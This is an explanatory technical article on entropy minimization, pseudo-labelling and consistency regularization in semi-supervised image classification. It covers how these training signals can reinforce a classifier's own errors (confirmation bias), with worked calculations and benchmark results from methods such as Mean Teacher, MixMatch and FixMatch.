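# Entropy minimization and confirmation bias in semi-supervised learning

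## Learning from a few labels and many unlabelled examples

Semi-supervised learning means training a classifier on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled one. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, and it ordinarily learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. Photographs are cheap to collect but expensive to label, especially when they are medical scans that a doctor has to label. Labels therefore usually cover a small part of the data, roughly 1 to 10 per cent according to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020). Researchers hope the unlabelled examples can make up for some of the missing labels.

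Since the late 2010s, most semi-supervised methods have trained classifiers to make confident predictions on unlabelled inputs and to keep those predictions the same when the input changes slightly (consistency). Neither objective uses the correct label, so a classifier that starts out wrong about some inputs can satisfy both by becoming more confident in its errors. Researchers call this failure confirmation bias.

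### Logits, cross-entropy and entropy

For each input, a neural-network classifier computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is the log-odds. Logits of 2.2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

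Training on a labelled example means adjusting the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is −log p(true class). With natural logarithms, the prediction above has a loss of 0.105 if the picture shows a cat and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Computing this loss requires knowing the true class, which an unlabelled example doesn't provide.

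Entropy requires no such knowledge. It measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. A 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.325, and a 100/0 prediction has zero. Entropy minimization adds the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the unlabelled inputs, to the training loss. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect as encouraging confident predictions whatever the class. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.325 whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

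### Why unlabelled inputs can help at all

Unlabelled examples do not obviously help a classifier learn. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio start from the standard statistical method of choosing the classifier that makes the observed labels most probable. An unlabelled input could belong to any class, so it contributes the logarithm of the sum of all the class probabilities. That sum is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the input has no effect on which classifier is chosen. Learning from unlabelled inputs therefore requires assuming some connection between where inputs lie and which class they belong to.

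Semi-supervised learning usually relies on the cluster assumption, which says that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), note that this is equivalent to saying that the boundary between classes should pass through regions where data are sparse, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In their example of telling a handwritten "0" from a "1", an image on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, which few people write.

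In a simple two-class example, the inputs form two tall, narrow clouds of points, side by side with a clear gap between them. Only two points have labels, an A near the top of the left cloud and a B near the bottom of the right one. Someone who saw only those two points might draw the boundary halfway between them, where it would run nearly flat and cut through both clouds. With all the points visible, the vertical gap is the natural place for it. Entropy minimization favours the same correction, because a network's predictions are least certain near the boundary, so average entropy is low when few inputs lie there.

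The assumption can be false, and Grandvalet and Bengio built a case where it is. They generated two clusters of points in 50 dimensions but set the labels so that the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. A mixture model, which fits one bell-shaped cloud to each class, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled points. Their entropy-minimizing classifier did about as well as one trained on labels alone, because cross-validation pushed the weight on the entropy term close to zero. Cross-validation repeatedly holds out some labelled examples to test each setting, so with too few labels it could not have protected the classifier.

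Even when the assumption holds, the benefit depends on how much the classes overlap. In Grandvalet and Bengio's other simulations, where the clusters did match the classes, unlabelled points helped mostly when there was little overlap.

### Self-training, pseudo-labels and consistency

The oldest way of using unlabelled data is to let the classifier label it. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine for detecting an unknown, fixed pattern that appeared at random times. With a teacher to tell it when the pattern was present, the machine converged to the best possible detector. When Scudder replaced the teacher with the machine's own output, it no longer did so, though in any practical case it performed almost as well. Work on semi-supervised learning grew in the 1970s with statistical models that treated each class as a Gaussian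 distribution, and again in the 1990s with text classification. As far as Chapelle and colleagues could tell, the term "semi-supervised learning" took on its present meaning in 1992.

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe self-training as a loop. A classifier is trained on the labelled set and then labels the unlabelled examples it is most confident about. Those examples are added to the training set and the classifier is retrained. The loop repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or the classifier isn't confident enough about any that do. Selecting examples matters because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the classifier labelled everything in the first round, the retrained classifier would perform just like the original. Chapelle and colleagues were uneasy about self-training because its effect depends on the learning method inside the loop, and for some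 methods they found it unclear which assumption about the data it relies on.

The labels that the classifier assigns are called pseudo-labels. Lee (2013) introduced them to deep learning in *Pseudo-Label*, with a simple method that treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label and updates this choice after every change to the weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method cut the error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Lee's pseudo-labels are "hard", meaning that they give all the probability to one class. A "soft" pseudo-label keeps the whole predicted distribution, so a 90/10 prediction becomes a 90/10 target. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) found in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that soft pseudo-labels worked better in their system.

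Consistency regularization starts from data augmentation, which makes altered copies of an input without changing its class. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) lists flipping, cropping, shifting the colours, adding noise and blanking out a patch among the usual alterations for images. A mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier should give both pictures the same prediction, and the loss penalizes any difference. If the classifier gives one copy class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.6 and 0.4, the mean squared difference is 0.09. Some methods vary the network instead of the picture, for instance by switching off random units, and compare the two outputs.

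Under the cluster assumption, regions with few examples separate the classes, so a small alteration to an image should rarely move it into another class. But a classifier that assigns 50/50 probabilities to every image is perfectly consistent, which is one reason to train for confidence as well. A classifier that predicts "cat" with complete certainty for every image is both consistent and confident, a state researchers call collapse. In ordinary semi-supervised training, the labelled examples discourage collapse because each labelled dog classified as a cat increases the loss.

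### How to read the error rates

Researchers usually test these methods by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. They most often use CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels from one of ten classes such as cats, horses and cars. A common version of the test keeps 4,000 training labels. Researchers often also use SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with 73,257 training images. The error rate is the share of test images the trained classifier gets wrong.

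A semi-supervised method's error rate is hard to judge without knowing the same network's error rates when trained on the labelled examples alone and when trained with every label restored. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) measured both on CIFAR-10 with a 13-layer network. Their method, Mean Teacher, is a consistency method whose targets come from a running average of the network's weights.

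| Labels kept | Error with labels only | Error with Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.43% | 21.55% |
| 2,000 | 33.94% | 15.73% |
| 4,000 | 20.66% | 12.31% |
| 50,000 | 5.82% | 5.94% |

With 4,000 labels, training with the unlabelled images closed a little over half the gap between the error rates of 20.66% and 5.82%. Later methods reduced the error much further. The best result Kage and colleagues list for 4,000 labels is an error of 3.12% (96.88% accuracy), though on a different network.

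Such differences can change results substantially. Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main methods on one shared network and gave each method, and the labels-only baseline, 1,000 trials to find good settings. Mean Teacher's error with 4,000 labels was 15.87%, rather than the 12.31% reported earlier. Baselines in earlier papers had varied even more, with two teams reporting labels-only errors of 34.85% and 20.66% on ostensibly the same network. A weak baseline inflates a method's apparent improvement. One consistency method cut error from 34.85% to 12.36% in its original paper, a gain of about 22 points, but from 20.26% to 16.37% in the shared test, a gain of about 4.

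Hiding labels also makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. Every hidden-label image in CIFAR-10 belongs to one of the ten classes. Oliver and colleagues contrast this with someone who wants to recognise ten particular faces and collects photographs of strangers, almost none of whom will be among the ten. When the researchers mismatched the classes of the labelled and unlabelled images in this way, performance could fall drastically. The validation set, the labelled data that researchers set aside for choosing settings, was also often unrealistically large. On SVHN it often held about 7,000 labels while the training set had 1,000, although anyone who had those extra labels in practice would train on them.

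Pre-training has since made CIFAR-10 a much easier benchmark. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, therefore assembled six harder datasets, including retinal scans and satellite images. They tested four semi-supervised methods on them, starting from CLIP and DINOv2, two models pre-trained on huge image collections. Fine-tuning on the few labels alone often matched those methods, whether the team adjusted all of the model's weights or only a small fraction. Oliver and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2018, when they pre-trained a network on a large labelled image collection, fine-tuned it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and got an error of 12.09%, against 13.13% for their best semi-supervised method.

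The unlabelled images still helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the pooled pseudo-labels of several differently fine-tuned models, they beat the existing methods on most of their tasks. The older CIFAR-10 results, from networks that began with random weights, are now a poor guide to choosing a method for a new image problem. They remain good evidence about how training a network on its own predictions succeeds or fails, because the networks in those experiments learned only from the few labels and their own guesses.

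### Confirmation bias

In semi-supervised learning, confirmation bias means that a model fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, which makes its mistakes more confident and harder to undo. Tarvainen and Valpola used the term for a model that generates its own training targets and gives them so much weight that it stops learning anything new. Arazo and colleagues applied it to pseudo-labels in particular and described the result as a model that tends to resist further change. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for an unlabelled photograph of a dog, so the pseudo-label is "cat". Training on that label might raise the probability to 0.9. The loss against the pseudo-label then falls from 0.51 to 0.11, just as it would if the photograph showed a cat. The loss against the true label rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but this goes unmeasured because the true label is missing. On the next pass,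 the photograph counts as a confident example of a cat, and the classifier is likely to move towards calling similar dogs cats too.

### Where there are no labels to hide

The same problem now arises with language models. People cannot supply reliable labels for some tasks, because the questions are too hard for the available experts or the answers would take too long to check properly. For these cases, researchers have again proposed training signals based on consistency and confidence, such as whether a model's answers fit together, how often repeated attempts agree, and how much probability the model gives to its own answer. With CIFAR-10, experimenters can count the wrong pseudo-labels afterwards by comparing them with the hidden labels, but they cannot do this for questions that nobody can answer reliably.

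## What minimizing entropy does to a classifier

In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio proposed training a classifier to maximize

C(θ, λ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) − λ Σ H(p(· | xⱼ; θ))

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and the second over the unlabelled ones. θ stands for the classifier's weights, and λ is the unlabelled-loss weight, which sets how much the entropy counts relative to the labels. Suppose the classifier gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each on an unlabelled photograph. With λ = 1, becoming certain of either class improves C by 0.693, even if that class is wrong. Raising the probability of a labelled photograph's true class from 0.5 to 1 improves C by the same amount.

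The entropy term comes from a Bayesian prior, which describes how plausible each classifier is before anyone looks at the labels. The average entropy of the class given the input, H, measures how much the classes overlap, and unlabelled data help most when that overlap is small. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore assumed that H has a small expected value and chose the prior that adds as little as possible to that assumption. This prior is proportional to exp(−λH), so its logarithm gives the −λH term in the objective. Setting λ = 1 gives the objective they attributed to self-training. They expected smaller values of λ to work better because these limit the influence of the unlabelled data.

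The gains in their experiments were modest. They used logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary, on 75 variants of an artificial two-class problem. The average error was 14.9% without the unlabelled points, 14.1% with the entropy term, and 10.4% with every label known. In a favourable case with 50 labels, where no classifier could get below 5%, the error fell from 10.8% with 50 unlabelled points to 8.3% with 1,500. On photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, which is about the margin of error.

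### The push on a single prediction

The effect on one prediction follows from a short calculation. Let z be the logit for "cat" against "dog", so that the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then:

H = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

dH/dp = −log(p/(1−p)) = −z

dp/dz = p(1−p)

dH/dz = −z·p(1−p)

Gradient descent moves z against this derivative, so each step changes z by an amount proportional to z·p(1−p). Since p(1−p) is never negative, the change has the same sign as z. The formula doesn't include the true class, so a prediction that leans towards "cat" moves further towards "cat" even when the true class is different.

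The size of the push depends on confidence: it is zero at p = 0.5, where z is zero, peaks at about 0.22 when p is near 0.82, and falls to about 0.05 at p = 0.99. If each step moved the logit by exactly z·p(1−p), a prediction of 0.6 would take ten steps to reach 0.9. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 for two nearly identical photographs would drift toward 1 and 0.

A real network's weights affect many predictions at once, so it can't adjust each photograph's logit separately, and the pushes from different photographs add up. The simplest shared weight is a constant added to every "cat" logit. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on two unlabelled photographs and 0.4 on three others. The first two push the constant up by 0.22 each and the other three push it down by 0.10 each. The constant rises, which moves the other three predictions towards "cat" even though the classifier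 favoured "dog" for them. This starts to correct three mistakes if all five photographs show cats, but starts to spoil three correct answers if they all show dogs. Entropy minimization therefore helps when the confident predictions are mostly right.

Early in training there is little reason to expect that. Kamnitsas, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering*, pointed out that the entropy term can push points further towards whichever side of the boundary they happened to start on. In their example, points that could move freely in a plane were arranged in two circles, with one label each and a straight boundary. The entropy term pushed each point at right angles to the boundary, whichever circle it belonged to, so it could work directly against the labelled loss. They added that a different model or optimizer might have solved this example.

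### Hard pseudo-labels and sharpened targets

Training on a hard pseudo-label also rewards confidence, but the strength of its push varies differently with the predicted probability. The loss is −log p, where p is now the probability of the favoured class, and gradient descent raises that class's logit in proportion to 1−p. The table compares this push with those from entropy minimization and from a sharpened target, which is a softer kind of pseudo-label.

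| Probability of favoured class | Entropy | Hard pseudo-label | Sharpened target (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.400 | 0.092 |
| 0.82 | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In a binary classifier, a hard pseudo-label produces its largest gradient on the logit where confidence is lowest. At a confidence of 0.51, this gradient is 49 times the one from entropy minimization. Above about 0.78, the entropy gradient is larger. The large pseudo-label gradient at low confidence is one reason to use pseudo-labels only above a confidence threshold.

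Lee argued that pseudo-labels are in effect equivalent to entropy minimization. Both losses reach zero only when the prediction is certain, but the table shows that they push predictions toward certainty differently. On MNIST with 600 labels, Lee found that pseudo-labels cut average entropy from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test digits. Wrong pseudo-labels would also have lowered the entropy, but the test error fell too, from 8.57% to 5.03%.

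Sharpening takes a predicted distribution and moves its probability towards the most likely class. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, a method that combines several semi-supervised techniques, used a temperature T:

Sharpen(p, T)ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

MixMatch sets the temperature T to 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the classifier gives two altered copies of a photograph the predictions 90/10 and 60/40. MixMatch first averages them to 75/25. Squaring gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, and rescaling gives a target of 90/10. The entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.325 nats. A lower temperature sharpens more, and as T approaches zero the target becomes a hard pseudo-label.

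The pushes in the table's last column are for a cross-entropy loss against the sharpened target. MixMatch uses the squared difference between the prediction and that target, which is bounded and therefore less sensitive to wrong guesses.

With three or more classes, hard and soft methods can push the runner-up's logit in opposite directions. Minimizing entropy pushes the logit zᵢ of class i by pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and z̄ is the probability-weighted average of the logits. For a prediction of 45/40/15, the entropy term raises the first two logits by 0.095 and 0.038 and lowers the third by 0.133. Sharpening with T = 0.5 also raises the first two. A hard pseudo-label raises the first by 0.55 but lowers the second by 0.40, so it separates the top two classes much faster than the entropy term does.

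### Two cheap ways to lower entropy

A flexible network has two easier ways to lower its entropy than moving the boundary into a gap between clusters.

One way a classifier can lower its entropy is to scale up its logits. If it multiplies every logit by ten, no predicted class changes, so the error rate stays the same. But a 60/40 prediction becomes 98/2, and its entropy drops from 0.673 to 0.086. The labelled loss discourages this only when the classifier gets labelled examples wrong, because scaling increases the loss on those mistakes. A large network often fits its few labels perfectly, as Lee's did, and then larger logits reduce the labelled loss as well.

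The other way to lower entropy is to bend the boundary around individual points. Oliver and colleagues showed this with a small network on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A good boundary would follow the gap between the crescents. After 1,000 training steps with the entropy term, the network was extremely confident at every point, with entropy close to zero on the unlabelled points, yet the boundary cut through the crescents. Entropy is measured only at the data points, so a boundary that passes between two neighbouring points adds almost nothing to the loss.

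Both shortcuts depend on logits that change steeply. Suppose the logit can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. A point 0.1 units from the boundary then has a logit of at most 0.2 and a probability of at most 0.55, and it can become confident only if the boundary moves away. If the logit can change by 100 per unit, the same point can reach a logit of 10 and a probability of 0.99995 without the boundary moving.

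Grandvalet and Bengio warned about this in 2004. Their derivation replaces the true average entropy with an average over the sample, and they noted that the replacement fails for "wiggly" functions that change abruptly between data points. So they added a penalty for functions that were not smooth. For logistic regression this was weight decay, which limits the slope by keeping the weights small. Logistic regression also has a flat boundary that cannot bend around points, a protection that deep networks lack. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another remedy, and Lee got the best results using it without weight decay.

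### Why it works better in combination

Oliver and colleagues reported in 2018 that entropy minimization alone had not produced competitive results. Their main comparison did not test it alone, but it did include pseudo-labels, which also reward confidence without comparing altered copies of an image. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 20.26% using only the labeled data, 17.78% with pseudo-labels, and 13.86% with virtual adversarial training (VAT). VAT is a consistency method that looks for the tiny change to an image that would most alter the prediction, then penalizes the difference in prediction.

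Adding the entropy term to VAT lowered its error from 13.86% to 13.13% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.63% to 5.35% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. Both gains are small, and the SVHN gain is close to the variation between runs. VAT's developers had found larger gains. Without data augmentation, the entropy term cut VAT's error from 14.82% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN in their results, as listed by Kamnitsas and colleagues.

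VAT penalizes both shortcuts, which suggests why combining it with entropy minimization works. It penalizes predictions that change when an image changes slightly, as happens when the boundary winds between neighbouring points or the logits are steep near the data. Moving the boundary into a gap in the data then becomes the easier way to lower entropy. The entropy term also penalizes the undecided predictions that consistency alone would accept.

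Confidence mattered far more in MixMatch. When Berthelot and colleagues removed the sharpening step, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.80% to 27.83% with 250 labels, and from 6.00% to 10.59% with 4,000. This is probably partly because MixMatch averages predictions over altered copies of each image, which tends to flatten its targets. Without sharpening, the unlabelled loss would train the network towards those flatter targets.

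### Splitting the entropy in two

The most recent reworking of the loss comes from Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*. They rewrote the entropy in terms of the logits:

H = −Σ pᵢzᵢ + log Σ exp(zᵢ)

Minimizing the first term pushes logit i by pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄ + 1), which favours the classes that are already likely. Minimizing the second pushes it by −pᵢ, which lowers the logits of likely classes the most. At p = 0.99 in the two-class case, the first push is 1.035 and the second is −0.990, so they nearly cancel, leaving the 0.045 in the table above.

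Ma and colleagues see two faults in this. They call the fading push near certainty "reward collapse" and argue that confident predictions should be the most reliable ones to learn from. That holds only if the model is well calibrated. A fading push is an advantage when a confident prediction is wrong, and they found that strengthening the second term helps reject confident errors from poorly calibrated models. The other fault is "easy-class bias", a drift towards assigning too many inputs to the classes that are easy for the model. The five photographs above show how this can begin, with a few confident predictions shifting doubtful ones towards the same class.

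Their replacement, AdaDEM, divides the loss on each example by the total size of the first term's pushes, so that examples count more equally. It also replaces the example's own probabilities in the second push with a running average over examples that the model currently puts in the same class. Suppose the photographs classified as cats average 90/10. A photograph at 0.99 then gets a push of about 0.13 towards "cat", nearly three times the push from ordinary entropy minimization. A photograph at 0.60 gets a push of about 0.20 away from "cat". Unlike ordinary entropy minimization, AdaDEM can therefore push a weak prediction away from the class it favors, but it does so without any information about whether that class is wrong.

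Ma and colleagues tested AdaDEM on six image datasets, including satellite images (EuroSAT), human tissue (TissueMNIST) and birds (Semi-Aves). They used vision transformers, a newer kind of network, so their results are not comparable with the 2018 error rates. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where they tried several numbers of labels, it gives the average. FixMatch is a 2020 method that combines consistency with confident pseudo-labels.

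| Dataset | Entropy minimization | AdaDEM | FixMatch | FixMatch with AdaDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| STL-10 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| EuroSAT | 76.5 | 83.7 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| TissueMNIST | 47.3 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 49.9 |
| Semi-Aves | 59.9 | 61.0 | 68.2 | 67.9 |

AdaDEM beat ordinary entropy minimization on all six datasets, though its advantage was mostly in settings with few labels. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 66.2% with two labels per class, but only from 84.4% to 85.1% with 25. It still trailed plain FixMatch on every dataset except TissueMNIST, so repairing the entropy term did not make up for the missing consistency term. Adding AdaDEM to FixMatch greatly improved accuracy on EuroSAT and slightly reduced it on STL-10 and Semi-Aves, where the drops were no larger than the variation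 between runs.

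## How consistency and confidence are combined in one loss

A consistency term and a confidence term each give a low loss to some useless classifiers, but mostly to different ones, which is the main reason for using both. Suppose four ten-class classifiers have learned nothing useful, and each receives two altered copies of every unlabelled photograph. The table gives the mean squared difference between each classifier's two predictions and the entropy of each prediction.

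| Predictions on unlabelled photographs | Difference between copies | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every class, on every photograph | 0 | 2.303 |
| Certain, but of a different class for each copy | 0.2 | 0 |
| Certain that every photograph shows a cat | 0 | 0 |
| Certain and consistent, with cats and dogs swapped | 0 | 0 |

A classifier can minimize the consistency loss by giving every image the same uncertain prediction, and it can minimize the confidence loss by assigning any labels with certainty, however arbitrary. Predicting "cat" with certainty for every image minimizes both. Labels can rule out this collapse, and so can an assumption about class proportions, since only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show cats. If a classifier minimizes both losses and predicts the right proportions but assigns the wrong classes, only labels can reveal the error.

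Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) were early to combine the two terms, in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They noted that consistency alone could produce trivial predictions on unlabelled images, and added a term that pushes each prediction towards a single class.

Self-supervised learning shows the failures most clearly because it uses no labels. A student network learns to match a teacher's distribution over categories that have no assigned meaning. *Asymmetric Dual Self-Distillation for 3D Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with 4,096 such categories. Without any safeguard, the predictions became uniform, with the maximum entropy of 8.318. When the researchers only sharpened the teacher's predictions, the network's summary output put a probability of 1 on the same category for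 every input. Adding "centering" prevented both failures. Centering shifts the teacher's logits by their running average so that no category dominates, which in effect assumes something about class proportions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) uses the same two safeguards and reports that centering alone encouraged uniform predictions, while sharpening alone had the opposite effect.

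A cross-entropy loss between a teacher's prediction q and a student's prediction p already contains a measure of confidence and a measure of consistency. *Panda* (2025), which applies self-distillation to particle-physics data, splits it as follows:

cross-entropy(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the target, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's prediction is from the target. For a target of 90/10 and a student prediction of 60/40, the loss is 0.325 + 0.226 = 0.551. Most methods treat the target as fixed during each training step, so the step can reduce only the KL divergence. To make the student more confident as well, they have to add an entropy term or make the target more certain.

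### Steadier targets

The first methods in this line had no explicit confidence term and concentrated on producing better targets. In the Pi-model, which Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced, the network processes every image twice. Each pass uses a different random shift or flip and switches off different units. The loss is

labelled cross-entropy + w(t) × mean squared difference between the two predictions

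The weight w(t) starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too quickly, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the data meaningfully. These runs included labeled data, so labels alone do not prevent such failures.

The squared difference rewards confidence a little. Suppose the two passes give logits that differ by 0.4 in a two-class problem. Around a logit of 0, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the squared difference is about 0.010. Around a logit of 3, the probabilities are 0.961 and 0.943, and the squared difference is only about 0.0003. A network that can't remove the noise in its logits can therefore lower the loss by making them larger.

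A target from a single noisy pass is unreliable. Laine and Aila's second method, temporal ensembling, replaces it with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z, target = Z / (1 − αᵗ)

Here z is the latest prediction and t counts passes through the data. The division corrects for Z starting at zero. With α = 0.6, predictions of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80 for "cat" in three successive passes give targets of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.73. The network now processes each image once per pass, which roughly halves the training time. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error fell from 12.36% for the Pi-model to 12.16%. With 500 SVHN labels, it fell from 6.65% to 5.12%.

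These targets change only once per pass through the data, which is slow when the dataset is large. Mean Teacher averages the network's weights after every training step instead:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

The student learns its weights θ by gradient descent, and the teacher, whose weights θ′ are a moving average of θ, supplies the targets. Tarvainen and Valpola set the decay rate α of this average to 0.99 early in training, so that the student's poor early weights would quickly lose influence, and to 0.999 afterwards, which averages over roughly the last thousand steps. On SVHN with 250 labels, the method's error was 4.35%, against 9.69% for their Pi-model and 27.77% for training on the labeled data alone. Replacing the 13-layer network with a larger residual network cut the CIFAR-10 error with 4,000 labels from 12.31% to 6.28%.

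### Adding confidence

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) has to find the change r, of length at most ε, that most alters a prediction, as measured by KL divergence. The gradient of the divergence is zero at r = 0, where the divergence is at its minimum, so it gives no direction to follow. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore computed the gradient at a tiny random change instead and set r to length ε in that gradient's direction. One such calculation was enough in practice. On a small network with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 18.56% with random changes and 14.87% with adversarial ones.

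The combined version adds the average entropy H directly:

labelled cross-entropy + KL divergence under the worst small change + H

On a larger network, the entropy term probably reduced error by less than Kamnitsas and colleagues' figures imply. They listed an error of 14.82% for VAT alone, but Miyato and colleagues reported 14.18% in their results table. With ordinary shifts and flips as well, VAT and the entropy term together reached an error of 10.55%.

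MixMatch has no separate entropy term because its averaged and sharpened targets, such as the 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" target in the earlier example, already train the network to make confident predictions. Berthelot and colleagues also applied mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. If a mixture is 80% the photograph from that example and 20% a labelled dog, the target becomes 72% "cat" and 28% "dog". A mixture can combine labelled and unlabelled images, and the main image always has at least half the weight.

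With 250 labels, MixMatch had an error of 11.08%, while VAT, the next best method in the comparison, had 36.03%. In a separate test, removing the averaging step raised MixMatch's error from 11.80% to 17.09%, and removing mixup raised it to 39.11%, partly for reasons related to wrong pseudo-labels. Using a Mean Teacher average to produce the targets did not help.

### Stronger alterations

All these methods altered images only slightly. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA), Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) argued that the kind of alteration mattered more than earlier work had assumed. They used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotating an image, changing its contrast or reducing its number of colours. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 10.94% with only cropping and flipping, 5.43% with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the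 image, and 4.32% with RandAugment.

UDA makes its targets from lightly altered images and trains the heavily altered copies to match them. It sharpens each target with a temperature of 0.4 and, on CIFAR-10, ignores images whose highest predicted probability is 0.8 or less. The method also works on text. Xie and colleagues altered film reviews by translating them into French and back, and started from BERT, a pre-trained language model that they had adapted to unlabelled reviews. With 20 labelled reviews, UDA reduced the error from 6.50% to 4.20%, compared with 4.51% for a BERT model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

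Xie and colleagues explained the benefit with a graph. Draw a line between two images whenever an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the true class, one label settles the class of every image connected to it, directly or through a chain of other images. A group with no labelled image remains undetermined. If group i contains a share Pᵢ of the images, and someone labels m images at random, the chance that a new image falls in an undetermined group is

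Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ

With 40 labels drawn at random, the chance that a given group has no label is 1.5% for ten equal groups and 67% for a hundred. Stronger alterations connect more images, so there are fewer groups and fewer labels are needed. But an alteration that changes the class, such as rotating a 6 until it looks like a 9, connects groups that should stay separate and spreads wrong labels between them. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen.

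### FixMatch step by step

FixMatch simplifies UDA by replacing the sharpened target with a hard pseudo-label. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, used the same settings for all their CIFAR and SVHN experiments. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Flip or shift the labelled images slightly and compute their average cross-entropy, ℓₛ, against the true labels.
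3. Flip or shift each unlabelled image slightly and compute its class probabilities, q.
4. If the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold τ, here 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label ŷ. Otherwise, ignore the image for this step.
5. Alter the same unlabelled image strongly, for instance with RandAugment followed by Cutout, and compute the cross-entropy of the new prediction against ŷ.
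6. Add up these losses and divide by 448, counting the ignored images as zero. This gives ℓᵤ.
7. Adjust the network's weights to lower ℓₛ + λℓᵤ, with λ = 1.

Written out for N unlabelled images, the unlabelled loss is

ℓᵤ = (1/N) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] × (−log p(ŷ | strongly altered image))

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-label supplies the confidence, and the two differently altered copies supply the consistency.

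A batch of four unlabelled photographs shows what the loss rewards. FixMatch never sees the true classes in the first column.

| True class | Prediction on weak copy | Pseudo-label | Probability of that class on strong copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat, 0.97 | Cat | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Dog | Dog, 0.80 | None | – | 0 |
| Dog | Cat, 0.96 | Cat | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| Horse | Horse, 0.99 | Horse | 0.90 | 0.105 |

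The losses add up to 1.820, so ℓᵤ is 0.455. If ℓₛ is 0.200, the total loss is 0.655. The threshold excludes a correct prediction with confidence 0.80 but admits a wrong one with confidence 0.96, which contributes two thirds of the unlabelled loss. Training on the wrong prediction makes the network more likely to classify a distorted image of a dog as a cat.

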